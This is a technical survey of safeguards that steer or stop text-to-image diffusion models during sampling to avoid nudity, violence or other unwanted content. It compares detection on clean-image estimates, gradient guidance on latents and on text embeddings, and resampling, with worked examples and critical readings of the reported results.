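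Suppose a noisy latent is equally likely to become a nude figure or a clothed one, and a detector would give them harm scores of 0.9 and 0. The average harm score is 0.45. The average image blends the two figures, and the detector might not find a body part in it. If it finds nothing, a safeguard that relies on it will not intervene, even though half of the possible outcomes are harmful.

Practical systems depart further from the theory. Tan and colleagues compute the estimate after applying classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the prompt's influence, so the result is no longer the average in Tweedie's formula. In latent models, the averaging also happens before decoding. Because the decoder is not linear, decoding the average latent gives a somewhat different result from averaging the decoded images.

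Na and colleagues bound the error of the first approximation:

|E[g(x₀)] − g(E[x₀])| ≤ L · m₁

L is the Lipschitz constant of the safety function, the steepest rate at which g can change as the image changes. m₁ is the mean deviation, the average distance between the possible clean images and their mean. As the noise falls, x_t is compatible with fewer clean images, and those that remain are close together, so the mean deviation shrinks towards zero and the bound shrinks with it.

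*One step further with Monte-Carlo sampler to guide diffusion better* (2026) proves another bound, which applies to functions whose slope changes gradually. It equals half the Lipschitz constant of the gradient times the total variance of the possible clean images. Variance scales with the square of distance, so this bound tightens faster near the end of sampling.

The two-dimensional example from Na and colleagues is simple enough to check both. Along its vertical coordinate, the prompt gives values with mean 0 and variance 1, and safety is g(x) = exp(−(x − 2)²/2). If x_t = 0, the clean estimate is 0 at every noise level, and the possible clean values have variance 1 − ᾱ_t.

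| | ᾱ_t = 0.25 | ᾱ_t = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.241 | 0.137 |
| Score of the average | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Actual error | 0.106 | 0.002 |
| Bound from the mean deviation | 0.419 | 0.048 |
| Bound from the variance | 0.375 | 0.005 |

The shortcut underestimates safety by almost half at the higher noise level, but the error is negligible near the end of sampling. Both bounds are loose, though they correctly predict this decrease.

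These bounds are less informative for a real detector. L can be very large for a deep network, and if a detector discards boxes below a confidence threshold, its score jumps when a box crosses that threshold, so no finite L exists. The bounds also cover only the score's value. Guidance uses the score's slope, which can be wrong even when the value is accurate, as in Sahu and colleagues' rippling classifier.

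### When harm becomes visible

Whether early estimates are good enough therefore has to be tested. Tan and colleagues show clean-image estimates for prompts that name celebrities, and the person is recognisable by step 10 of 50. They also plot the average probability of harm at each step, using 100 prompts. With both CLIP and the vision-language model, the curves for safe and unsafe prompts are clearly separated early in sampling. This is encouraging, but we cannot tell from averages how many individual images a detector would misjudge at step 10.

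*InGuard* trained detectors on clean-latent estimates from five generators and compared them with detectors that used the finished images. After 44% to 50% of the steps, the average F1 for pornography, gore and five cartoon characters was only 0.26 to 1.71 percentage points lower. Some information was available even at the first step. However, because the detectors were trained on such estimates, the result doesn't show that an off-the-shelf detector could use this information.

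T2S2, the method from Sakurai and colleagues, uses an off-the-shelf CLIP model to check for nudity in only the first 10 of 28 sampling steps, and changes the text embedding when it finds any. On Stable Diffusion v1.4 with the larger of two computing budgets, this cut the share of P4D prompts that produced detectable nudity from 73% to 5%. CLIP must therefore have detected the nudity within those 10 steps in most cases. The median generation time for harmless captions stayed at about 1.8 to 1.9 seconds however much extra computation the budget allowed, so CLIP was not simply flagging every image.

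Sakurai and colleagues note that the step at which harm appears varies with the prompt, the starting noise and the model, and that fine details are unreliable while the noise is strong. A nude figure that fills the frame should therefore show up sooner than a small weapon or a tattooed symbol.

The harm score is least reliable in the early steps, when the image is still unclear but there is the most scope to change it. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) reports that if the prompt changes in the later steps, the image mostly keeps the features it acquired in the early ones.

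### Cheaper checks during generation

Decoding an estimate at many steps takes time and memory. *EDGE-Shield* (2026) still decodes the estimate and compares its embedding with those of reference images of forbidden content. Other systems avoid the decoder. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a small network to predict, directly from the latent, the score that the full pipeline of decoder and detectors would give. The detector in *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) classifies the predicted noise, and Wukong uses features from inside the denoising network. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) compares the activations from the prompted and unprompted passes that classifier-free guidance already requires.

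Detectors that rely on a model's internal features are hard to move to another model because latents and features differ in shape and meaning. Yang and colleagues designed FlowGuard, a detector, to work across generators. It stops harmful generations but does not steer them.

FlowGuard replaces the usual decoder with a linear one, which computes each pixel as a weighted sum of latent values plus a constant. Each generator has its own linear decoder, with between 12 and about 310,000 parameters. The output is a blurred picture of 128 × 128 pixels with slightly wrong colours, but the subject is still recognisable. Yang and colleagues report that 100 pairs of latents and images are enough to fit a decoder, although they used 2,000 per generator in their experiments.

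One method decodes the noisy latent rather than the clean-image estimate, so the picture is still full of noise. A low-pass filter removes the finest variation, which is mostly noise at this stage. The detector, a vision transformer, is trained on a curriculum to handle the remaining noise. Training begins with pictures from steps 30 to 49 and moves in four stages to steps 20 to 30. All pictures from one generation carry the label of the finished image, which a vision-language model assigns for training and people assign for testing. Without the curriculum, the F1 score peaked at 0.78 around steps 20 to 25 and fell to 0.67 by step 49, even though the picture was getting clearer. With the curriculum, F1 rose to 0.95.

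At step 20 of 50, FlowGuard's F1 was between 0.86 and 0.90 on the five generators used in training, and between 0.74 and 0.88 on four others. For the new generators, Yang and colleagues fitted only the linear decoder and left the detector unchanged. The last column below gives the F1 of the Falcons.ai classifier, which flagged everything:

| Generator | Used in training | Share of harmful images caught | F1 | F1 of flagging everything |
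|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Yes | 88% | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| FLUX.2 | Yes | 90% | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Qwen-Image | No | 87% | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| SDXL | No | 66% | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | No | 65% | 0.74 | 0.73 |

FlowGuard missed about a third of the harmful images on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, its F1 score is barely higher than that of flagging every image, but F1 doesn't count harmless images correctly let through. Accuracy does, and FlowGuard's accuracy is 80%, compared with 58% for flagging every image.

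The reported accuracy of the Falcons.ai classifier doesn't match the stated test set for Qwen-Image, which has 496 harmful images and 200 harmless ones. The classifier flagged every image, so it should have been right 71% of the time, but the reported figure is 50%. The two classifiers may not have been tested on the same images.

Stopping at step 20 avoids 30 of the 50 denoising steps, but only for images that FlowGuard flags. The linear decoder saves time and memory on every image it checks. Yang and colleagues report that it cuts decoding time from 8.1 to 0.2 seconds and peak memory by over 97%. With 50 images at once, the ordinary decoder needed more than 28,000 MiB and the linear one less than 500 MiB. The 8.1-second baseline looks high for decoding a single latent. Tan and colleagues' CLIP version decodes and scores an estimate at every step and also computes gradients, yet it adds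 only 2.7 seconds per image in total, though on different hardware.

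## Steering the image with the gradient of the score

Data-space guidance uses the harm score of a clean-image estimate to change the noisy latent or the predicted noise. Safe Data Guidance (SDG), which Na and colleagues built as a comparison for their text-embedding method, follows the theory most closely. Other methods skip part of the calculation to save time and memory.

### From the safe score to an update

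SDG approximates the unknown term in the safe score, ∇ log q(o=1 | x_t, c), where the gradient is again with respect to x_t. The same noisy latent could lead to many clean images x₀, so the probability of a safe result is an average over them:

∇ log q(o=1 | x_t, c) = ∇ log ∫ q(o=1 | x₀, x_t, c) · q(x₀ | x_t, c) dx₀

Na and colleagues assume that safety depends only on the finished image. Given x₀, the noisy latent and the prompt then add no information, and they drop out of the first factor:

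= ∇ log ∫ q(o=1 | x₀) · q(x₀ | x_t, c) dx₀

They also assume that the safety function g is proportional to q(o=1 | x₀), so the constant factor drops out of the gradient:

= ∇ log E[g(x₀)]

The two approximations from the previous section finish the derivation:

≈ ∇ log g(E[x₀]) ≈ ∇ log g(x̂₀)

Adding this to the network's prompted score s_θ gives SDG:

s_SDG(x_t, c, t) = s_θ(x_t, c, t) + ∇ log g(x̂₀)

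A sampler that works with predicted noise makes the equivalent change

ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, c, t) − ρ · √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ∇ log g(x̂₀)

where ρ is the update scale. Bayes' rule calls for ρ = 1.

In the one-dimensional example from the previous section, the prompt gives values with mean 0 and variance 1, and safety is g(x) = exp(−(x − 2)²/2). With ᾱ_t = 0.25 and x_t = 1, the clean estimate is 0.5, the predicted noise is 0.87, and the slope of log g at the estimate is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. A small change in x_t moves the estimate by half as much, so the slope with respect to x_t is 0.75. A single SDG update lowers the predicted noise to 0.22, which raises the clean estimate to 1.63. The exact answer is 1.14. SDG moves the estimate in the right direction but too far, even with a perfect network and safety function, because it scores the average image.

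With real scorers, ρ = 1 is not special. Na and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 5 for nudity and from 1 to 40 for violence. To remove the styles of Van Gogh and of Kelly McKernan, a contemporary artist, they used 200 and 2,000. Their artist score hardly varies from image to image, so its gradient is tiny and needs a large multiplier.

SDG removed Van Gogh's style in most cases. Na and colleagues asked GPT-4o to pick the most likely of five artists for each image. Without a safeguard, it picked Van Gogh for all 20 images whose prompts named him, compared with 30% with SDG. For the other four artists, its accuracy fell only from 89% to 83%. The version of SDG that targets nudity damaged harmless images more. On COCO captions, FID rose from 23.22 to 26.90, and the CLIP score fell from 31.96 to 29.97, the lowest of the ten safeguards in the comparison. Few of these captions call for nudity,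 so NudeNet probably responded to many clean-image estimates of harmless scenes.

### Universal Guidance

SDG is a safety version of a general method. Bansal, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models*, set out to steer a diffusion model with any off-the-shelf network, such as a face recogniser or an object detector, without training either model again. They change the predicted noise to

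ε̂ = ε_θ + s(t) · ∇ ℓ(x̂₀)

where the loss ℓ measures how far the clean-image estimate is from the goal and s(t) is the strength. With ℓ = −log g and s(t) = √(1 − ᾱ_t), this is SDG with ρ = 1. Bansal and colleagues mention a related method from 2022, by Chung and colleagues, which also took the gradient at the expected clean image. They say its results covered only simpler functions, such as non-linear blurring.

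Their name for this update is forward guidance. It sometimes kept images realistic but missed the goal, and raising the strength made sampling unstable, because the latent moved away from plausible images faster than the denoiser could bring it back. They therefore added backward guidance, which searches for a change Δ to the clean estimate that lowers the loss, usually over several gradient steps, and then converts it into a change in the predicted noise:

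ε̃ = ε̂ − √(ᾱ_t/(1 − ᾱ_t)) · Δ

The method also uses self-recurrence, in which the sampler adds fresh noise back to the latent after each denoising step and repeats the step, up to ten times in the experiments. The repeats give the denoiser more chances to repair damage from the guidance, but sampling time grows in proportion to their number.

Yoon, Myoung and colleagues (2023), in *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback*, used the same approach to keep unwanted content out of images. They tested it on harmless stand-ins for harmful content, such as watermarks on pictures of churches. They trained small classifiers on a few dozen to a few hundred labelled images and followed the gradient of the classifiers' log-probability. With Stable Diffusion v1.4 and the prompt "A photo of a human", the share of images with unwanted text fell from 23.7% to 1.24%.

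They also compared guidance with generating images and rejecting the bad ones. The task was to generate pictures of tench, a fish that ImageNet photographs often show in an angler's hands, without a human face. Faces appeared in 68.6% of the unguided images. Guidance with a classifier trained on 20 images cut this to 17.8%. Rejection with the same classifier left faces in 32.0% of the accepted images, or 29.8% with a stricter cut-off, and discarded about three quarters of the generated images. Rejection with a perfect classifier would leave no faces, but an imperfect one lets through the images it misjudges. Guidance may do better because it can move images well past the decision boundary, where the classifier makes fewer mistakes.

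### What the gradient passes through

To compute the gradient, software runs the diffusion network, the decoder and the scorer in order, then works backwards with the chain rule. It finds how the score depends on each pixel, how the pixels depend on the clean latent, and how the clean latent depends on the noisy one. This requires storing the intermediate results of every layer on the path, which ordinary sampling can discard immediately.

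The gradient of the score cannot pass through a step that is not differentiable. In their face experiments, Bansal and colleagues used one network to find the face and another to recognise it. The first network removes overlapping boxes by a rule that has no gradient, so they treated the crop as fixed and differentiated only through the second network. Similarly, the boxes that a nudity detector drops contribute nothing to the gradient.

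The diffusion network is usually the part of the gradient path that needs the most compute. In Stable Diffusion v1.4 it has about 860 million parameters, and classifier-free guidance runs it twice per step. Backward guidance leaves the network out of the path, which makes it practical for Bansal and colleagues to take several gradient steps. A very large scorer, such as the 8-billion-parameter vision-language model that Tan and colleagues use, can need more compute than the diffusion network.

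Leaving out the network also changes the direction of the update. For a perfect network, the clean estimate responds to the noisy latent according to

∂x̂₀/∂x_t = √ᾱ_t/(1 − ᾱ_t) · Cov(x₀ | x_t, c)

where Cov is the covariance of the possible clean images. If none of those images differ in a certain direction, the covariance in that direction is zero and the gradient loses that component. The network thus filters out pixel patterns that would fool the scorer but would not occur in a plausible image. A program that treats the predicted noise as fixed uses 1/√ᾱ_t instead, which is the same in every direction. In the one-dimensional example, the slope would be 3 instead of 0.75, and the SDG formula would push the clean estimate to 5.0, far beyond the safest value of 2. Methods that take this shortcut need their own step sizes, and they lose the filter.

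### Modular Energy Steering

Tan and colleagues' method, Modular Energy Steering, takes the shortcut. Each of its 50 steps runs as follows:

1. Predict the noise with classifier-free guidance and take an ordinary sampling step to the next latent.
2. Compute the clean-image estimate from the new latent, reusing the noise prediction.
3. Decode the estimate, compute the log-odds of harm ℓ with CLIP or a vision-language model, and convert them to a probability p.
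4. If p is 0.5 or less, keep the new latent and go on to the next step.
5. If p is above 0.5, add fresh noise to the latent, then subtract 10 · p · ∇ℓ.

With a deterministic sampler such as DDIM, the estimate in step 2 matches the one the sampler would get from the old latent. Recomputing it only expresses it in terms of the new latent, which the method changes next. Because the noise prediction came from the old latent, the gradient passes through the scorer and the decoder but not through the diffusion network.

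Tan and colleagues describe the added noise as a form of exploration. Unlike self-recurrence, their method does not repeat the step after adding noise. It computes the gradient before adding the noise and applies it afterwards, so the gradient comes from a slightly different latent than the one it changes.

On Stable Diffusion v1.4, the method blocked most nudity and hardly affected harmless images. The table compares it with SAFREE and SGF, another guidance method, which relies on a curated set of images. The SGF figures come from the SGF paper, but Tan and colleagues rescaled the running time to match their hardware.

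| Safeguard | Attack success, P4D | Attack success, MMA-Diffusion | FID | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 95.2% | 20.50 | 4.01 |
| SAFREE | 40.4% | 59.0% | 23.51 | 5.32 |
| SGF | – | 29.7% | 23.73 | 4.06 |
| Modular Energy Steering, CLIP | 10.5% | 15.5% | 20.73 | 6.70 |
| Modular Energy Steering, vision-language model | 11.2% | 11.5% | 21.11 | 10.32 |

SGF is much faster, and it beat the CLIP version on two other prompt sets, with 5.1% against 10.1% on Ring-A-Bell and 16.4% against 21.8% on UnlearnDiffAtk. Small differences in these results mean little, since P4D has 147 prompts with one image each and the gap between 10.5% and 11.2% is a single image. In a separate comparison of scorer sizes, the same CLIP model let through 6.8% on P4D and 7.7% on UnlearnDiffAtk, the latter about a third of its rate in the main results. The results clearly show a large drop from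 the unprotected model, but the exact rates are uncertain.

The side effects were much worse on newer models. On Stable Diffusion 3, the CLIP version cut attack success on P4D from 70.1% to 22.4%, but FID rose from 29.04 to 56.26. Tan and colleagues call the FID "slightly degraded", which is hard to accept when it nearly doubled and had risen by only 0.23 on v1.4. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, attack success fell from 58.5% to 8.2% and FID rose from 25.60 to 35.28. The CLIP score dropped by less than one point on both models, so the images still matched their captions and the damage was probably to their appearance. Tan and colleagues used the same constant of 10 throughout, although the models have different latent spaces. A smaller value might have degraded the images less.

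Even on v1.4, guidance sometimes added high-frequency texture, a fine pattern that does not belong in the picture. The researchers suspect that the latent drifts off the path the sampler normally follows, and suggest extra constraints as future work. The lack of filtering by the diffusion network may contribute, since adding fine texture is a typical way to change a classifier's output without changing the image's content.

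In a test with 20 celebrities, Tan and colleagues also used the method to block up to 18 at once, and report that the others remained recognisable. They evaluated the images with a smaller CLIP model from the same developer as the scorer, so the two models may make the same mistakes.

### SFW sampling

In *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* (SFW stands for "safe for work"), Carvajal Reyes, Fontbona and Tobar (2025) take the gradient at the clean estimate itself. They start from a "harmfulness density", meant to describe how likely an image is to be harmful. In practice, it is the CLIP cosine similarity h between the image and a user-chosen concept. This similarity is not a probability density, since it can be negative and does not sum to 1. They argue that the missing normalizing constant does not affect the gradient of the logarithm, and report that they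 saw no negative values.

Their conditional trajectory correction changes the clean estimate only if the similarity reaches a threshold:

x̃₀ = x̂₀ − ρ · ∇ log h(x̂₀) if h(x̂₀) ≥ τ

x̃₀ = x̂₀ otherwise

Here the gradient is with respect to x̂₀. DDIM then builds the next latent from the corrected estimate and the original noise prediction:

x_(t−1) = √ᾱ_(t−1) · x̃₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_(t−1)) · ε_θ

The factor √ᾱ_(t−1) limits the effect of early corrections. When ᾱ_(t−1) is 0.01, a tenth of the change reaches the next latent, while near the end of sampling almost all of it does. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues chose τ = 0.23 and ρ = 75 by looking at sample images.

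The threshold exempts low-risk images from guidance, because they consider the density unreliable there. It also compensates for a flaw in the update. In *Safe Sampling for Score-based Models*, the slides for the thesis behind this work, Carvajal Reyes (2024) describes negative classifier guidance as steering towards 1 − h, but subtracts ∇ log h in the update. If h were a probability, the correct term would be h/(1 − h) times as large. Subtracting ∇ log h would then push nine times too hard at h = 0.1, and only a ninth as hard as it should at h = 0.9. Without a threshold, the safest images would receive the strongest unwarranted changes.

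When there are several concepts, the thesis averages their similarities or uses only the highest few. Using only the single highest worked best, and the concept with the highest similarity can differ at each step.

Carvajal Reyes and colleagues take the gradient at the clean estimate for two reasons. Doing so uses less GPU memory, because it avoids backpropagating through the diffusion network. It also carries over a guarantee from an earlier method, Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion, that the next latent will very probably stay among plausible noisy latents. The guarantee assumes that clean images form a linear subspace and that the autoencoder reconstructs them perfectly. Neither assumption holds for Stable Diffusion, and the researchers acknowledge some loss of quality in their examples.

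They tested three choices of concept on I2P prompts tagged as sexual, violent or harassing, with about 16,000 images for each. ESD, a fine-tuning method, served as the comparison. The figures are the shares of images that each detector flagged:

| Safeguard | NudeNet | Q16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | 30.8% |
| SFW, "violence and nudity" as one concept | 8.5% | 26.6% |
| SFW, concepts from Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 6.6% | 35.9% |
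| SFW, four separate concepts | 5.3% | 27.9% |
| ESD | 4.0% | 26.3% |

Carvajal Reyes and colleagues write that the four-concept version had the lowest nudity rate of all the models, but their table gives a lower rate for ESD. Using the safety checker's concepts reduced nudity but raised the share of images that Q16 classified as inappropriate, an increase that a nudity detector alone would have missed. Those concepts are all sexual, so they do nothing to reduce violence, and the researchers suspect that degraded images may also look more disturbing.

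The threshold limited the effect of guidance on harmless COCO prompts. With the four-concept version, the similarity between image and prompt fell only from 0.320 to 0.317 for these prompts, compared with a fall from 0.338 to 0.268 for prompts written to produce unsafe images. Aesthetic ratings predicted by a model fell from 5.08 to 5.00 for the harmless group and from 5.34 to 4.55 for the unsafe group.

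### Scores without a gradient

A scorer whose gradients are unavailable, such as GPT-4V, can still help to choose among candidate images. *Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models* (2026) describes sequential Monte Carlo, in which the sampler denoises several candidates in parallel, scores their clean-image estimates, and draws a new group from them that favours the higher-scoring ones. If four candidates have safety scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and the weights are proportional to the scores, each draw picks them with probabilities of 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%. The sampler copies some candidates, drops others and continues denoising.

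Gradients can pull samples away from realistic images, as *VASR* (2026) points out. Resampling avoids this because each candidate follows the model's ordinary denoising process, but it can only choose from what the model produces. If 95% of the images for a prompt are harmful, four independent candidates will all be harmful 81% of the time. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) notes that resampling is exact only with infinitely many candidates and exact estimates of their value.

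Gradient guidance also takes a lot of computation. Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling*, compared how much several methods need over 100 sampling steps. An ordinary image took 200 evaluations of the diffusion network. Universal Guidance took 400, not counting the backward passes, and resampling among four candidates took 800. They measured how well images matched their prompts, not safety. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, resampling unfinished images scored 53.0 out of 100 on GenEval, which tests objects, counts and positions. Finishing all four images and keeping the best scored 53.9 with the same number of network evaluations. Their own method runs a few coarse denoising steps ahead from each candidate and scores the resulting previews. It reached 56.3 with 928 evaluations.

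## Steering the text embedding instead of the image

Data-space guidance does not change the text embedding, so at every step the network still receives the prompt that led towards the harmful image, and its next prediction can undo part of the correction. Na and colleagues observe that unsafe images often come from prompts with unsafe content, explicit or implied. Their method, Safe Text Embedding Guidance (STG), scores the clean-image estimate just as SDG does, but applies the gradient to the embedding c. This affects the latent only indirectly, because the network then denoises it under a different condition.

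### One step of the method

At each sampling step that permits an update, the program does the following:

1. Predict the noise from the latent x_t and the current embedding c, and compute the clean-image estimate x̂₀.
2. Decode the estimate and compute its safety g(x̂₀). If the harm score −g is below the threshold τ, keep c and go to item 5.
3. Differentiate g(x̂₀) with respect to c.
4. Replace c with c + ρ · ∇_c g(x̂₀).
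5. Take the denoising step with the resulting embedding.

When an update takes place, the sampler therefore uses the score

s_STG(x_t, c, t) = s_θ(x_t, c + ρ · ∇_c g(x̂₀), t)

The embedding influences x̂₀ only through the network's noise prediction, so the gradient has to pass back through the diffusion network as well as the scorer and the decoder. Modular Energy Steering saves computation by leaving the network out of the gradient path, but STG can't do that, so each of its updates takes a lot of time and memory.

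The one-dimensional example from the earlier sections shows the arithmetic. There the embedding is simply the mean of the prompt's distribution, c = 0, and the clean estimate is

x̂₀ = √ᾱ_t · x_t + (1 − ᾱ_t) · c

With ᾱ_t = 0.25 and x_t = 1, the clean estimate is 0.5. The safety function g(x) = exp(−(x − 2)²/2) has a slope of 0.487 there, and a small change in the embedding c moves the clean estimate by 0.75 times as much, so ∇_c g is 0.365. With ρ = 1, the embedding moves from 0 to 0.365 and the clean estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.77. The exact answer is 1.14, and reaching it would take a ρ of about 2.35.

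The program does not restore the original embedding afterwards. In the example, the next step begins with c = 0.365, and a further update would add to that. Later steps therefore keep the benefit of an earlier correction, or the effect of a false alarm, even if the harm score has dropped below the threshold and updates have stopped.

### What a change of embedding can do to the image

Let J be the matrix of derivatives ∂x̂₀/∂c, which describes how the clean estimate responds to each number in the embedding. By the chain rule, ∇_c g = Jᵀ∇g, where ∇g is the gradient with respect to the clean estimate. Moving the embedding by ρ times this gradient changes the estimate by approximately

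Δx̂₀ ≈ ρ · J Jᵀ ∇g

and raises the safety score by about ρ · ‖Jᵀ∇g‖². That quantity is never negative, so a small enough update cannot lower the score. The factor J Jᵀ removes any part of ∇g that no change of the embedding could produce. If a faint pixel pattern would fool the detector but no condition makes the network draw it, STG cannot add it.

This protection has limits. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, the embedding consists of 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, 59,136 in all, while the latent for a 512 × 512 image has 16,384. The restriction therefore does not come from having fewer numbers to adjust. Most points in the embedding space also correspond to no text, and gradient updates can move the embedding to them. Concept Inversion, one of the attacks in the STG experiments, also uses this freedom. It learns an embedding for an invented word that makes a safeguarded model produce what its developers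 tried to remove.

### Diffusion Adaptive Text Embedding

STG is a safety version of a method from largely the same research group. Na, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Adaptive Text Embedding for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, wanted images that match their prompts better. Their method, DATE, uses a function h that rates the clean estimate against the prompt. One choice of h is CLIP similarity, and another is ImageReward, a model of human preferences. DATE looks for the embedding with the highest h within a distance ρ of the original one. Over a short distance h is nearly linear, so the best choice is to go the full distance along the gradient:

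c_t = c + ρ · ∇_c h / ‖∇_c h‖

The formula divides the gradient by its length, so ρ is the distance the embedding moves. STG's update rule and algorithm omit this division, although a diagram caption in the STG paper mentions a normalised gradient. Without the division, the embedding moves further where the safety score is steep and hardly at all where it is flat, and a suitable ρ depends on the scale of the score. In the DATE experiments, the raw gradient improved FID from 18.66 to 18.46, while the normalised gradient improved it to 17.91.

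The main DATE experiment used 5,000 COCO captions and Stable Diffusion v1.5. It compared DATE with Universal Guidance, which applies the gradient to the image.

| Method | Minutes per 64 images | FID | CLIP similarity | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed embedding, 50 steps | 5.64 | 18.66 | 0.3204 | 0.213 |
| Fixed embedding, 70 steps | 7.87 | 18.27 | 0.3199 | 0.214 |
| Universal Guidance | 8.25 | 18.56 | 0.3216 | 0.222 |
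| DATE with CLIP, updates at 10% of steps | 7.82 | 17.90 | 0.3237 | 0.236 |
| DATE with ImageReward, updates at 10% of steps | 7.82 | 18.61 | 0.3224 | 0.479 |
| DATE with ImageReward, updates at every step | 24.20 | 18.17 | 0.3224 | 1.297 |

For about the same computing time, updating the embedding with CLIP gave slightly better results than Universal Guidance on all three measures. In the last two rows, updating at every step nearly tripled ImageReward, the score DATE was maximising, but CLIP similarity did not change. A large gain on the guiding score does not guarantee a gain on an independent one, so a nudity detector that guides the sampler is a poor measure of the outcome.

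Several smaller experiments in DATE are also relevant to STG. Replacing the gradient with a random vector gave the same results as no update, so the improvement comes from the gradient's direction and not from disturbing the embedding. The useful direction also changes between sampling steps and between images. About 85% of pairs of sampling steps had update directions with a cosine below 0.1, and for different images from the same prompt the cosine stayed below 0.05. This favours recomputing the correction for each image over finding one improved embedding per prompt. The argument for recomputing may be weaker for safety, since the direction away from nudity could well be more constant than the direction towards a better match with a caption.

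DATE can start each update from the original embedding or from the last updated one. Starting from the last updated one generally gave higher CLIP similarity, and in that case DATE adds a penalty on the distance from the original to keep the meaning from drifting. STG also continues from the last embedding but has no such penalty, so only the threshold, ρ and the number of updates allowed limit how far the embedding can move from the original prompt's embedding.

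### Theorem 1

STG does not begin with Bayes' rule, as SDG does. It simply raises a safety score. Na and colleagues connect the two with a theorem about the effect of the new embedding on the noisy latent. Let g_t(x_t, c) be the average of g(x₀) over the clean images that could have led to x_t, and let ∇ without a subscript be the gradient with respect to x_t. Then

∇ log q(x_t | c + ρ∇_c g_t) = ∇ log q(x_t | c) + ∇{ρ · (∇_c g_t)ᵀ ∇_c log q(x_t | c)} + O(ρ²)

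The proof needs only a first-order Taylor expansion. For any small change δ in the embedding,

log q(x_t | c + δ) = log q(x_t | c) + δᵀ ∇_c log q(x_t | c) + O(‖δ‖²)

Substituting δ = ρ∇_c g_t makes the error term of order ρ². Taking the gradient of both sides with respect to x_t then gives the theorem, provided the functions are smooth enough for the error to stay of that order.

The right-hand side has the same form as the safe score in Bayes' rule, which is the ordinary prompted score plus ∇ log q(o=1 | x_t, c). Matching the second terms gives the probability of safety that STG implicitly uses:

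q(o=1 | x_t, c) ≈ exp(ρ · (∇_c g_t)ᵀ ∇_c log q(x_t | c))

The exponent is a dot product of two directions in the embedding space. ∇_c g_t is the change of prompt that would make the finished image safer, and ∇_c log q(x_t | c) is the change that would make the current noisy latent more likely. The product is large and positive when the two align, meaning the latent already fits a safer prompt better than the given one. For example, if the prompt describes a nude bather but the unfinished image could equally become a bather in a swimsuit, a prompt with "swimsuit" is both safer and compatible with the latent. If the safer prompt would describe a quite different picture, the two directions oppose each other and the product is negative.

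Na and colleagues conclude that STG makes images safer while preserving the model's original distribution. The likelihood gradient does let the model's estimate of how plausible an image is influence the guidance, which a raw detector gradient does not. But the theorem doesn't bound how far the resulting images depart from the original ones, or establish that the implied probability is the true one. As written, the implied probability exceeds 1 whenever the two directions agree, so it is at best proportional to a probability.

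The first-order approximation is also reliable only for small updates. In the one-dimensional example, we can compute the neglected term exactly. At ρ = 1, the first-order change in log q is 0.183 and the neglected term is −0.017, or 9% as large. At ρ = 10, the two are 1.83 and −1.67, so they almost cancel and the approximation is useless. The error depends on how far the embedding moves, which depends on the slope of the score as well as on ρ. In the DATE experiments, results sometimes got worse when the permitted distance grew, and Na and colleagues suspect errors in the same kind of Taylor approximation.

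The algorithm also differs from the theorem in a subtler way. The updated embedding depends on x_t, and the theorem differentiates through that dependence. By the product rule, the gradient of the extra term has two parts, one from the change in ∇_c log q and one from the change in ∇_c g_t. The sampler instead uses the network's score at a fixed embedding, which contains only the first part. In the example, using the score at the clean estimate for g_t, the theorem's extra term is 0.26ρ and the sampler's is 0.18ρ. The sampler's push has the right sign but is about 30% weaker, and the size of the gap varies with the image. Interpreting STG as guidance by an implied probability is therefore less exact than the formula suggests, even for very small ρ.

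Finally, the theorem concerns the true distribution q, but a sampler has only a network trained to approximate its score. The approximation is likely to be worst for embeddings unlike those of any training caption, and repeated updates can lead to such embeddings. *What Does Guidance Do?* proves, for mixtures of Gaussians and mixtures of distributions with bounded support, that even with a perfect network, guidance fails to sample from the reweighted distribution it is meant to produce.

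### A test with a known answer

To compare SDG and STG, Na and colleagues use their two-dimensional example, in which the prompt gives a round cloud of points centred at (1, 0) and safety is highest at (1, 2). Multiplying the prompt's density by the probability of safety means adding their exponents:

−½‖x − (1, 0)‖² − ½‖x − (1, 2)‖² = −‖x − (1, 1)‖² − 1

Normalising the density removes the constant and leaves the target, N((1, 1), I/2), a Gaussian centred at (1, 1) with half the original variance.

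The test uses two safety functions of r, which is again the distance from (1, 2). The function g₁ = exp(−r²/2) is proportional to the true probability, while g₂ = exp(−r⁴/2) has the wrong shape. With g₁, both methods moved the samples into the correct region, and Na and colleagues describe both as unbiased in their conference slides. With g₂, SDG's samples were further from the correct distribution, as measured by KL divergence, while STG's remained close to it.

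A simple calculation reproduces SDG's failure. Given g₂, SDG targets the prompt's density multiplied by exp(−r⁴/2). By numerical integration, that distribution has a mean of about (1, 1.42) instead of (1, 1) and an average variance of about 0.27 instead of 0.5, so the samples are too close to the safest point and too similar to each other.

Na and colleagues attribute STG's better result to the model likelihood in its guidance. The example also allows a simpler explanation. Its embedding is the centre of the cloud, so moving the embedding shifts the whole cloud, and both methods push the clean estimate in the same direction:

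SDG: Δx̂₀ = (1 − ᾱ_t) · ∇ log g(x̂₀)

STG: Δx̂₀ = ρ · (1 − ᾱ_t)² · ∇g(x̂₀)

Here the gradients are with respect to x̂₀. Apart from the factors in front, the two differ in a single respect, which is that SDG takes the logarithm of the safety function and STG does not. The table shows how much this matters at various distances from the safest point:

| Distance r | ∇ log g₁ | ∇ log g₂ | ∇g₁ | ∇g₂ |
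|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.00 | 16.00 | 0.27 | 0.005 |
| 1.5 | 1.50 | 6.75 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.61 | 1.21 |
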